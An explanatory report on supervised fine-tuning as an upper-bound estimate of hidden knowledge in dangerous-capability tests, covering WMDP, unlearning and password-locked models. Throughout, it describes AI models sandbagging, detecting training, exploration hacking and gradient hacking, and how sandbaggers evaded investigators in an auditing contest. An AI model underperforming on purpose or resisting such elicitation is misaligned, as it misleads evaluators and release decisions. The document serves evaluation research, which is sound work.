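# Supervised fine-tuning as an upper-bound estimate of what a model knows in dangerous-capability assessments

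## What a knowledge test measures and why its score can be too low

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Many assessments include a knowledge test, an exam on the dangerous subject or closely related topics. A model can do badly on this exam even if it has the knowledge. One way to look for knowledge the exam missed is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a finished model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Assessors train the model briefly on questions like those in the exam, with correct answers, then test it on other questions and treat the new score as an estimate of the most the model could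 know.

Evaluators take this extra step because they worry about a false low score. Dangerous-capability results commonly trigger safety plans of the form "if the model can do this, we add that safeguard". Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how an underestimate can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model with fewer safeguards than it needs, without users or outside parties understanding the risk.

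### What the questions look like

A harmless example from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a general exam set, is the question of which description fits bromine at standard temperature and pressure: (A) a colourless gas, (B) a red-brown volatile liquid, (C) a colourless volatile liquid or (D) a yellow metallic solid. The answer is B, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered 15,908 questions of this kind in 57 subjects for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), many from practice papers for real exams. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took the model's choice to be whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability as its next token (a word or piece of a word).

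The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has the same four-option form. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, though later work usually gives the count as 3,668. Publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so they collected questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed any that their experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. The two models they tested did about as well on the private set as on the public one, which is some evidence that WMDP scores reflect hazardous knowledge, though only in biology. Much of WMDP covers ordinary specialist knowledge. *Token Buncher* (2025) gives the example of a question about methods for screening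 DNA orders, which is defensive work.

Li and colleagues argue that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is unsafe, because the model may lack the reasoning to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. They take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge. A decision to release a model relies on the inference from a low score, which holds only if the model answered as well as it could.

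### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four letters on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology part of WMDP in tests by Li and colleagues. The formula converts this to *k* = 0.54, so the model knew a little over half of the answers. This estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two wrong options and then guesses gets half of such questions right, and the formula counts a third of them as known.

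Correcting for guessing also widens the margin of error by a third. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 76.5% (±4.2 points at 95% confidence) on the 408 chemistry questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Its corrected score is 69% (±5.6 points). The same model scored 86.4% on biology, so it can have little hidden knowledge of the kind that test measures. Possible hidden knowledge matters most when the score is low, as it may be for a small model, for a model whose developer tried to remove the knowledge, or on a harder exam than WMDP.

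### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) informally defines two terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability.

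Their example is translating single French words into English. If the model translates better when an assessor asks it to imitate a professional translator, it already had the skill. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt will also improve the translations, but this shows only that the model can look words up. Similarly, a better score on a chemistry exam with the textbook page attached shows only that the model can look up the answers.

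It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. A capability can also be hidden from an assessor who does not know a good prompt for it, even if other people do. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that their definition leaves out whatever a model would show only after a little fine-tuning, which anyone who can download the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) can do. A wider definition is more useful for knowledge tests, so "hidden knowledge" here means facts stored in the weights that the model does not give when asked in the ordinary way. "Elicitation" means any effort to make a model show its best performance, whether by prompting, tools or training.

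### Six causes of a low score

A model's default score is the score it gets as supplied, with ordinary prompting. A low default score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, but it can also result from refusal, a misread format, poor prompting, later training that suppressed the knowledge, or sandbagging.

Refusal is the most familiar reason a knowledge test's score can be too low. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so even innocent questions can go unanswered. On WMDP the effect is small, since the questions look benign. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found refusals in only one of the four models it tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) avoids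 the problem by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, which gives an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. Tests with longer and more openly harmful questions don't allow this method, but an assessor can instead use a helpful-only model, a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

The multiple-choice format can also hide knowledge. To answer the bromine question, a model has to know some chemistry and connect "red-brown volatile liquid" with the letter B. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tests the second skill separately with a synthetic task in which the model only has to pick the letter beside a given random token. The task requires no factual knowledge, so a model that fails it will fail MMLU regardless of what it knows. The study scores models by the text of the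 correct option as well as by its letter.

The prompt also affects the score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same GPT-3 model, the largest, on MMLU with two kinds of prompt. It scored about 37.7% when the prompt held only the question and 43.9% when it also held up to five solved examples. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 17% and 25%. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) explains that MMLU largely leaves the choice of prompt to the tester, which makes published scores hard to compare. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a case in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

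Suppression by later training is harder to judge. Li and colleagues devised an unlearning method, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge and leave the rest intact. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, so *k*, by the formula above, fell from 54% to 6%. To check whether the model still held knowledge that its answers didn't reveal, they trained a simple classifier on its internal activations for half of the questions and tested whether it could pick the right answers to the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the knowledge was inaccessible. But this result is evidence against only one simple way of extracting the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which unlearning and similar training only hid capabilities that a clever prompt could still recover.

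Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues, which found that leading models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their general performance. Researchers now build such models on purpose, for example password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer could produce the same behaviour by accident, through shallow unlearning or through anti-refusal training that replaces open refusals with quiet underperformance.

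The last possibility is that the model never learned the facts. For a small model, or one whose developer kept the subject out of its training data, this may well be the most likely explanation.

### Why the score cannot separate them

A score of 40% on a four-option multiple-choice test could come from a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses at the rest. It could equally come from a model that knows three-fifths of the answers but picks a letter at random on two-thirds of those questions, as well as on the ones it doesn't know.

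*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 69% on the chemistry part of WMDP by itself, and 43% inside a safety system that instructed it to choose answers at random whenever a question might involve dangerous information. The paper interprets the lower score as stronger mitigation of hazardous knowledge. That is fair for users who can reach GPT-4 only through that system, but 43% is too low as a measure of what GPT-4 knows, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score alone.

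A score well below chance would reveal that a model was hiding what it knows. Clinicians use forced-choice tests this way when they suspect a patient of feigning memory loss, because a patient who cannot remember scores at chance, and scoring well below it requires knowing the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models shifted towards particular answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers. In the follow-up work on option order, Llama-3-8B complied with such an instruction mainly by favouring one position. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers "C" scores 25%, the same score expected from a model that doesn't know the answers.

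Evidence beyond the score may not reveal whether a model is hiding what it knows, either. In a contest run by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three innocent models and missing one of the sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were hardest to catch when they had been trained to imitate a real, weaker model. This was a single contest with few models, and the team that prepared them was trying to deceive the investigators.

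### What supervised fine-tuning does

SFT begins with pairs. In the bromine example the input is the question with its four options, and the target is the single token "B". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training measures how far it is from the target by a number called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If the model gave "B" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9 it is 0.11. When the target is longer than one token, the losses for its tokens add up. In the notation of *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for an input *x* and a target answer *y*\* of *T* tokens,

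$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

where π with the subscript θ stands for the model with its present weights, and each token's probability depends on the input and on the target tokens before it. The question's own tokens do not enter the sum, so the model learns to answer and not to write exam questions.

An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Trainers usually average the loss over a batch of examples before each step. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. These settings vary a lot with the purpose. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for two epochs, in batches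 of 8 or 32 depending on the model's size. They tried three to five learning rates for each size and chose one that gave low losses on validation data. Greenblatt and colleagues, who often had only a few examples, got the best results from many epochs.

The training pairs must not include the test questions, because a model trained on the bromine question and its answer can repeat "B" without using any chemistry. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of the problems in each task for elicitation training and a separate 20% for measuring the result. The fine-tuned score is the model's score on held-out questions after SFT on other questions.

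Prompting changes the text that the model reads but not its weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by scoring whole responses and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. SFT also changes the weights, but it trains the model token by token to reproduce a supplied text, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The 2020 MMLU results gave an early indication of how much SFT might change a score. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0% with solved examples in its prompt. The two models had different pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), so the whole gap cannot be attributed to fine-tuning.

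A rise in the score also doesn't show where the new answers came from. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, at a much larger scale. A training step that makes "B" more probable lowers the loss equally whether the model had the fact about bromine and withheld it or never had it.

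## The argument that fine-tuning gives an upper bound

An assessor who only wants an upper bound on a model's knowledge doesn't need to know where its new correct answers came from. Suppose a model's score on a chemistry exam rises from 40% to 65% after SFT. The model may have withheld the extra answers before or learned them in training, but in either case 65% looks like a safe upper bound on what it knew at the start.

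*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a forum post on whether a model could resist this treatment, describes the most favourable set-up. This is on-distribution training, in which a random split of one pool of questions supplies both the training examples and the held-out test. The case for treating the resulting score as a ceiling has five steps:

1. A model that withholds a fact still stores it in its weights.
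2. A model that withholds facts on the test questions also withholds them on the training questions.
3. Training penalises the withholding.
4. Undoing the withholding takes far fewer examples than learning the facts would.
5. The fine-tuned score is therefore at least as high as any score that a user, an attacker or the model itself could later bring about.

### Where the argument comes from

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discussed the conditions for trusting such a test in a 2023 essay, "When can we trust model evaluations?". According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Hubinger's main worry about SFT was gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. Redwood is more concerned about "boring failures" such as poor demonstrations or too few of them.

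Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, used the same reasoning to argue that outside auditors need more access. As far as was publicly known, auditors of the leading proprietary models could mostly only send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to fine-tune as well, because harmful abilities that a developer has tried to train away can come back after fine-tuning on a few new examples. They also point out that fine-tuning depends on settings that developers may have spent weeks or months working out. An auditor without those settings could train the model badly and report an upper bound that is too low.

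In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives three reasons for not testing a model exactly as supplied. Someone might fine-tune the model later, if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee modifies them. Many users trying many prompts may find one that the assessors missed. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular test while keeping most of the ability. METR wrote the guidelines mainly for tests of autonomous work. It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, and it called its advice informed guesses.

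Commenters on AI safety forums argue that an assessor who leaves out fine-tuning has skipped a standard part of the test, because machine-learning researchers have long reported a model's score after fine-tuning on similar tasks alongside its scores with no examples or a few. Researchers also still compare newer methods with fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a method that restores withheld abilities by altering a model's internal activations, which uses fewer resources than training. Its main claim is that the method works as well as fine-tuning. The method needs an honest version of the model to copy from, which assessors of a real model may not have.

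### 1. A withheld fact stays in the weights

Joe Carlsmith's *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* depends heavily on this step. If the knowledge is already in the system, training only has to bring it out, and that pressure may be hard for a model to resist. Carlsmith quotes Carl Shulman's answer to a question about a communist spy on the Manhattan Project. The spy could do good work and keep his loyalties because his supervisors' praise did not rewire his brain, whereas after each batch of answers, training adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

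If the model never learned the facts, or later training destroyed them, there is nothing stored for fine-tuning to bring out. The fine-tuned score is still a valid upper bound, though it may be higher than necessary.

The upper-bound argument is weaker for abilities that a model doesn't already store. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model might fail at every component of a dangerous task and still pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. This objection matters little for a closed-book exam, where the prompt contains no such material. However, an upper bound on what a model knows doesn't limit what it could do with a textbook open.

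### 2. The model withholds on the training questions too

A random split is meant to guarantee this. With enough questions, the training and test sets either both contain some on which the model withholds its knowledge or both contain none. Redwood Research shows how the guarantee can fail when there are few questions. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks, one of which is colluding with another AI, and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If collusion is in the test set and is the only task on which the model sandbags, the model is never trained on a task it sandbags.

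Something similar happened in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues. One of the sandbaggers, a model called Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The investigators ran out of time to train it on those challenges, so they trained it on other tasks. Its hacking score did not change, and they classified it as innocent.

For a knowledge exam, the size of this risk is easy to work out. If a model withholds its knowledge on a fraction *q* of the questions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen training examples include none of them is

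$$(1-q)^n$$

When *q* is 2%, a training set of 16 examples has a 72% chance of including none of the affected questions, and a set of 200 has less than a 2% chance. But a model that withholds on only 2% of the questions lowers its score by at most two points. A random split therefore protects the average score fairly well even when the training set is small. It protects a conclusion that depends on a handful of crucial questions much less, so an assessor who cares about such questions needs training examples on the same narrow topics.

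A model might also detect whether it is in training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes experiments in which SFT at first reduced sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly restored it in some runs. The models had learned to answer correctly in training while remaining able to underperform in deployment. To prevent this, training and deployment must be indistinguishable to the model, including in their system settings and prompt format.

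An assessor measuring a model's knowledge only needs fine-tuning to stop the model sandbagging on the test. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that fine-tuning might remove a model's tendency to sandbag altogether, or might only teach it not to sandbag on questions like those in the training data. Either change is enough if the test closely resembles that data. The narrower change would be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to work honestly on everything else.

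### 3. Training penalises the withholding

A withheld answer raises the loss, so gradient descent pushes against the withholding. The penalty is only as good as the answers in the training data, however. Redwood Research expresses this as a guarantee with two limits:

$$\text{performance after SFT} \;\geq\; \min\left(\text{quality of the demonstrations},\ \text{model's ability to imitate them}\right)$$

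In their chess example, an assessor fine-tunes a model on grandmasters' moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably could not play at that level before. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been able to play better than one all along, since the training did not penalise it for hiding the extra skill.

Weak demonstrations can greatly lower the upper bound that fine-tuning gives. In the experiments that The Decoder describes, training guided by a very weak supervisor recovered 36% of a model's true ability on mathematics questions, down from 88%, and 60% on science questions, down from 99%.

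Multiple-choice exams largely avoid this problem because no demonstration can be better than the correct answer. Apart from any errors in the answer key, the model's own ability, rather than the quality of the demonstrations, limits its performance.

Rare withholding is harder to penalise. Suppose a model withholds on one question in a hundred, giving the right letter a probability of 0.05 when it could have given 0.9. The loss on that question is 3.00 instead of 0.11, but the average over the hundred questions rises by only 0.03. Redwood Research warns that training may leave such a small effect in place. Withholding this rarely would lower an exam score by one point, but it could matter much more if the decision depended on whether the model can do any one of a long list of dangerous tasks.

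### 4. Undoing the withholding takes few examples

A model that sandbags has to follow an extra line of reasoning, roughly that someone is testing it and it should do badly. Redwood Research expects gradient descent to remove this reasoning quickly if doing so lowers the loss, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. A few examples are enough to remove a model's refusals, and "do not refuse" is a similarly simple rule. Learning several hundred facts about chemistry, by contrast, takes data that contains those facts. The training examples don't contain the answers to the held-out questions, so the model can learn those answers only if it can infer them from the examples.

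Redwood also offers a more general version of this argument. If a model does well in deployment but badly on a similar test, it must be responding to some difference between the two, which may be as small as a few cues in the prompt. Training might then need to change the model only slightly to make it treat the test like deployment. Redwood presents this as a plausible guess about what gradient descent would do. Experiments on models with known hidden abilities mostly support it, and in the contest a single correct demonstration restored each sandbagger's performance on the task in question.

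*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) bases a measurement on the same idea. The method fine-tunes only a small random fraction of a model's weights, records how much of a behaviour appears, and compares the result with control models that the researchers believe lack the behaviour. If revealing a behaviour takes less change than teaching it, a model that was hiding the behaviour should need fewer adjustable weights to show it than the controls do.

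Gradient hacking is the most radical objection to this step, because it would let a model keep withholding what it knows however many examples it was trained on. In Hubinger's description, which Redwood quotes, the model checks whether its objective is still intact and fails badly if it isn't. Any small change to the objective would then worsen the answers and raise the loss, so gradient descent would avoid it.

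Nobody knows whether a model could resist SFT. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws evidence from research on tamper resistance, where developers deliberately train a model so that later fine-tuning won't remove its safeguards. These developers fully control the training data and the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Yet a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undid the protection from a leading method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). If developers with this much control cannot find weights that resist SFT, a model that can influence only its own activations and outputs is unlikely to do so.

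The post acknowledges that tamper resistance may improve, and that a model might begin scheming before these methods are applied in training. It also assumes a model of about human intelligence. Some assessors would fine-tune for fewer than a few hundred steps, so their tests could underestimate the capabilities of a model that its developer had made tamper-resistant for good reasons. If assessors suspect interference, Redwood suggests injecting noise into the model or training only parts of it.

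### 5. The score covers what anyone could later bring out

Redwood Research distinguishes two uses for an upper bound. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts one on what the model might do when something in deployment brings out dangerous behaviour that it didn't show in the test.

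A team of assessors sets the human bound by standing in for the adversary, and the bound holds if the team is better at the job. Redwood gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for. For the bound on the model's own behaviour, the stand-in is a version of the model that performs as well as it can on the test. Comparing staff numbers can't show that the assessors have found that version, so the argument has to depend on the first four steps.

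Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of evaluations in general, accept that the human bound is possible in principle. Assessors can have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune or a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

The bound can also stop holding over time. Redwood limits its argument to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because better tools and training methods can make the same model more dangerous a year later. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and add safeguards if the score rises. A developer that has published the weights can still repeat the test, but it can't withdraw the model if the score rises.

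### What "upper bound" means here

Let *s*(*M*, *e*) be the score that model *M* would get on the whole pool of questions if someone elicited its answers by method *e*. Let *E* be the set of methods that matter for the decision. It might include the prompts that users could try, the fine-tuning that an attacker could afford, and any conditions under which the model would use its knowledge unasked. The fine-tuned score *F* is an upper bound for that decision if

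$$F \;\geq\; \max_{e \in E} s(M, e)$$

Whether this holds is an empirical question that depends on what *E* contains. METR, for instance, aims to cover what "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" might achieve, which excludes an attacker with a large budget and a new idea. The assessor also knows *F* only approximately. A fine-tuned score of 60% on 408 held-out questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points, so a cautious upper bound would be 65%.

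The fine-tuned score can be too low. Barnett and Thiergart even argue that evaluations establish only lower bounds, because assessors have no principled way to show that they have elicited a capability as well as possible. They cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The model initially succeeded on 5% of them. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises its work), it succeeded on 71% in one attempt and on all of them with several.

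Their general point also applies to exams, but this example is weaker evidence for it there. Scaffolding helped the model investigate and test its ideas, and a question about a compound's boiling point leaves much less to investigate or test. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that fine-tuning might defeat sandbagging where people can supply the training data, as they can for known security flaws. They see no such remedy for abilities beyond human knowledge: "We can't train on examples we don't have." That limit doesn't apply to an exam written by experts, because they already know the answers.

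One can therefore accept most of their case and still use a fine-tuned score. The score is proof only that the model, after training, can do at least that well. Treating it as a ceiling also requires the assumptions in the five steps, which are more believable for some tests than for others.

The fine-tuned score can also be too high. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 13 percentage points when Taylor and colleagues gave it the password that switched off its sandbagging, and by 36 points when they trained it on a single demonstration. The password may have unlocked only part of Oak's ability, or the demonstration may have improved its technique. After training, one model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

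On a knowledge exam, this kind of overshooting can come from practice with the format or from taught knowledge, meaning facts the model first learned from the fine-tuning data. Overestimating a model's knowledge is usually the safer error in a release decision, but it may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model. Researchers also disagree about whether facts that a model learns so easily should count against it anyway.

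### Why facts are an easier case than long tasks

Carlsmith distinguishes tasks that people can perform from tasks they can only check. If a model fails a task that people can perform, they can demonstrate it and train the model on the demonstration. His example of a task that people can only check is hacking a computer that nobody else knows how to hack. The assessors would recognise success but can't demonstrate it, and they have nothing to reward if the model never shows a successful attempt. Exam questions are tasks people can perform, since writing the answer key is a demonstration.

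Fine-tuning on human demonstrations may not give an upper bound for long tasks that involve tools, even when people can do them, because the way a person works may be a poor way for a model to work. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training the agents to imitate the experts might make them perform worse, and the estimated upper bound would then be lower than what they could already do.

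Long answers create a further gap between training and testing. During SFT, the model predicts each token of the answer from text that someone else wrote, but during the test it continues its own text. A model that can tell its own text from someone else's could imitate the demonstrations in training and still sandbag in the test. This problem hardly arises with one-letter answers, because the assessor supplies all the text before the letter in both training and testing.

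When good demonstrations are unavailable, assessors can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the results. But a model can resist this training through exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying the actions that would be rewarded. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform using particular strategies. The models resisted reinforcement learning on multi-step biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on related tasks.

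Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, fall somewhere in between. Taylor and colleagues warn that training such a model on another model's demonstrations could disrupt its own style of reasoning. Even on an exam of plain facts, SFT on single-letter answers could teach a reasoning model to skip the thinking that helped it. Its fine-tuned score might then fall below its default score, in which case it would not be an upper bound. The assessor should use the higher of the two scores, which fits METR's advice to use the best-performing version of a model.

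### Whether prompting a helpful-only model is enough

Prompting a helpful-only model takes less work, because one such model can be used for every dangerous subject. Redwood Research thought this was sufficient for the models available when it wrote its essay. It argued that helpful-only training removes the causes of low scores that appear across many tasks, such as an aversion to harmful subjects, because the model would display them in that training too. The remaining causes would be narrow, chiefly sandbagging on a few important tests. Redwood thought that models at the time were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning that sandbagging requires and could not do it reliably.

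Evidence from 2026 has weakened the claim that models lack the ability to hide dangerous knowledge from their assessors. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. Recognising a test is different from failing it on purpose, however, and neither result shows a model hiding dangerous knowledge of its own accord.

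The assumption that general training removes the other causes also looks less secure. Taylor and colleagues tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, much as helpful-only training does. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's performance improved, and scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier studies had more success with this method, often using training data much closer to the test. Both sandbaggers had been deliberately trained to underperform, so the result may overstate how hard it is to improve performance in ordinary models.

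Developers still rely on helpful-only models and look for sandbagging in other ways. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview, another model graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology. Reading transcripts can catch clumsy sandbagging, but it failed against Cedar, the other sandbagger in the contest, because the investigators found no suspicious examples in its transcripts.

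Helpful-only prompting may still be adequate for most current models, but the case for relying on it alone is weaker than when Redwood made it. Adding SFT to a multiple-choice exam also takes little extra work, since the assessor already has the questions and answers and only needs to set some aside for training.

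## How many training examples are needed, and how close to the test they must be

Every question an assessor uses for training is one fewer for the test, so it matters in practice how many examples SFT needs. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers built to hide an ability. Researchers can't find this number from an ordinary model with a low score, because nobody knows how well it could have done.

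### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 to get round this problem. They trained each model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the target was a good answer from a strong model. When it didn't, the target was a poor answer from a much weaker model. In their notation, slightly simplified, the training data are

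$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where *x* is a problem, *y* is the target answer and "pwd" is the password, which goes both before and after the problem. The score with the password shows what the model can really do. The researchers then tried to raise the score without using the password, and measured how much of the gap each method closed.

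The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Eighty percent of the examples with poor answers included a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish. The model therefore had to learn to recognize that particular sentence, since other odd text also came with poor answers.

They used four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations used to unlock it |
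|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the error in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct letters |

These are small open models with one to seven billion parameters. The weak models at first made no real attempt at many of the problems, so the researchers used 10% of each dataset to train them to try. They used another 40% to lock the strong model. The remaining half supplied the elicitation examples and the held-out test, so neither set overlapped with the data used to create the lock.

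On MMLU, the prompt always included one solved question. Despite this, the locked model learned to answer badly, so an assessor who added a single solved example to the prompt would still have seen the low score.

### One long answer or a few hundred letters

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the same experiments, Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the paper's authors, said that eight demonstrations recovered most of the performance on mathematics. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations.

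For sets of fewer than 256 examples, Greenblatt and colleagues tried three training lengths, in which the model saw about 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. A model with only one demonstration therefore saw it hundreds of times. They reported results for whichever length gave the best average test score over three runs. Choosing by test score inflates the result, but the effect should be small with test sets of roughly 750 to 3,100 problems.

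The difference between the tasks is partly a matter of information. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of four letters, learning it provides

$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

Sixteen such answers provide 32 bits, and 300 provide 600. A worked solution of 200 tokens provides 100 bits even if each token adds only half a bit on average. Krasheninnikov similarly said that each MMLU example gives "basically just one token of information".

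Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a second reason, that a whole response is harder to memorise. Training can lower the loss on the bromine question by making the model answer honestly again, or by linking that one question to the letter B. Only the first change helps on other questions. A single letter is easy to memorise, but a 200-token solution is much harder, and a general shift towards competent answers lowers the loss on many of the solution's tokens at once.

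Some of the letters also push in the wrong direction. Suppose a locked model gets 25% of the questions right by default and could get 60% right if it answered honestly, and suppose the two sets of correct answers overlap only by chance. The training questions then fall into four groups:

- On 45%, the honest answer is right and the default answer is wrong, so training favours honesty.
- On 15%, both are right, so training does little.
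- On 30%, both are wrong, so the model can lower its loss only by memorising the letter or learning something new.
- On 10%, the default answer is right by luck and the honest one is wrong, so training favours the lock.

Out of 300 examples, about 135 would favour honest answers and 30 would favour the lock. Examples favouring honesty clearly outnumber those favouring the lock, but with only ten examples, that difference could easily be lost among the others.

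A few hundred examples is a large share of some exams. The chemistry part of WMDP has 408 questions, so training on 300 leaves 108 for the test, and the margin of error on a score of 60% grows from about 5 points to about 9. The assessor can avoid most of this loss by dividing the questions into four groups and training four times, each time on three of the groups, then testing on the one left out. Each run trains on 306 questions, and all 408 count towards the final score. The additional runs are little extra work for an exam with one-letter answers.

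### When good examples don't restore the full score

The researchers also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. After training, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B, possibly because copying all of its mistakes is hard. They still often scored far lower than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of any assessment that uses an earlier model's answers as demonstrations, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.

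A model may also be unable to copy good demonstrations. When the task was to explain errors in code, a model trained on the reference explanations still scored far below its score with the password. The strong version of the model had learned the task partly through reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations probably did not match the way it had learned to answer. Training on the strong version's own explanations instead almost closed the gap. These two cases correspond to the two limits in Redwood Research's guarantee.

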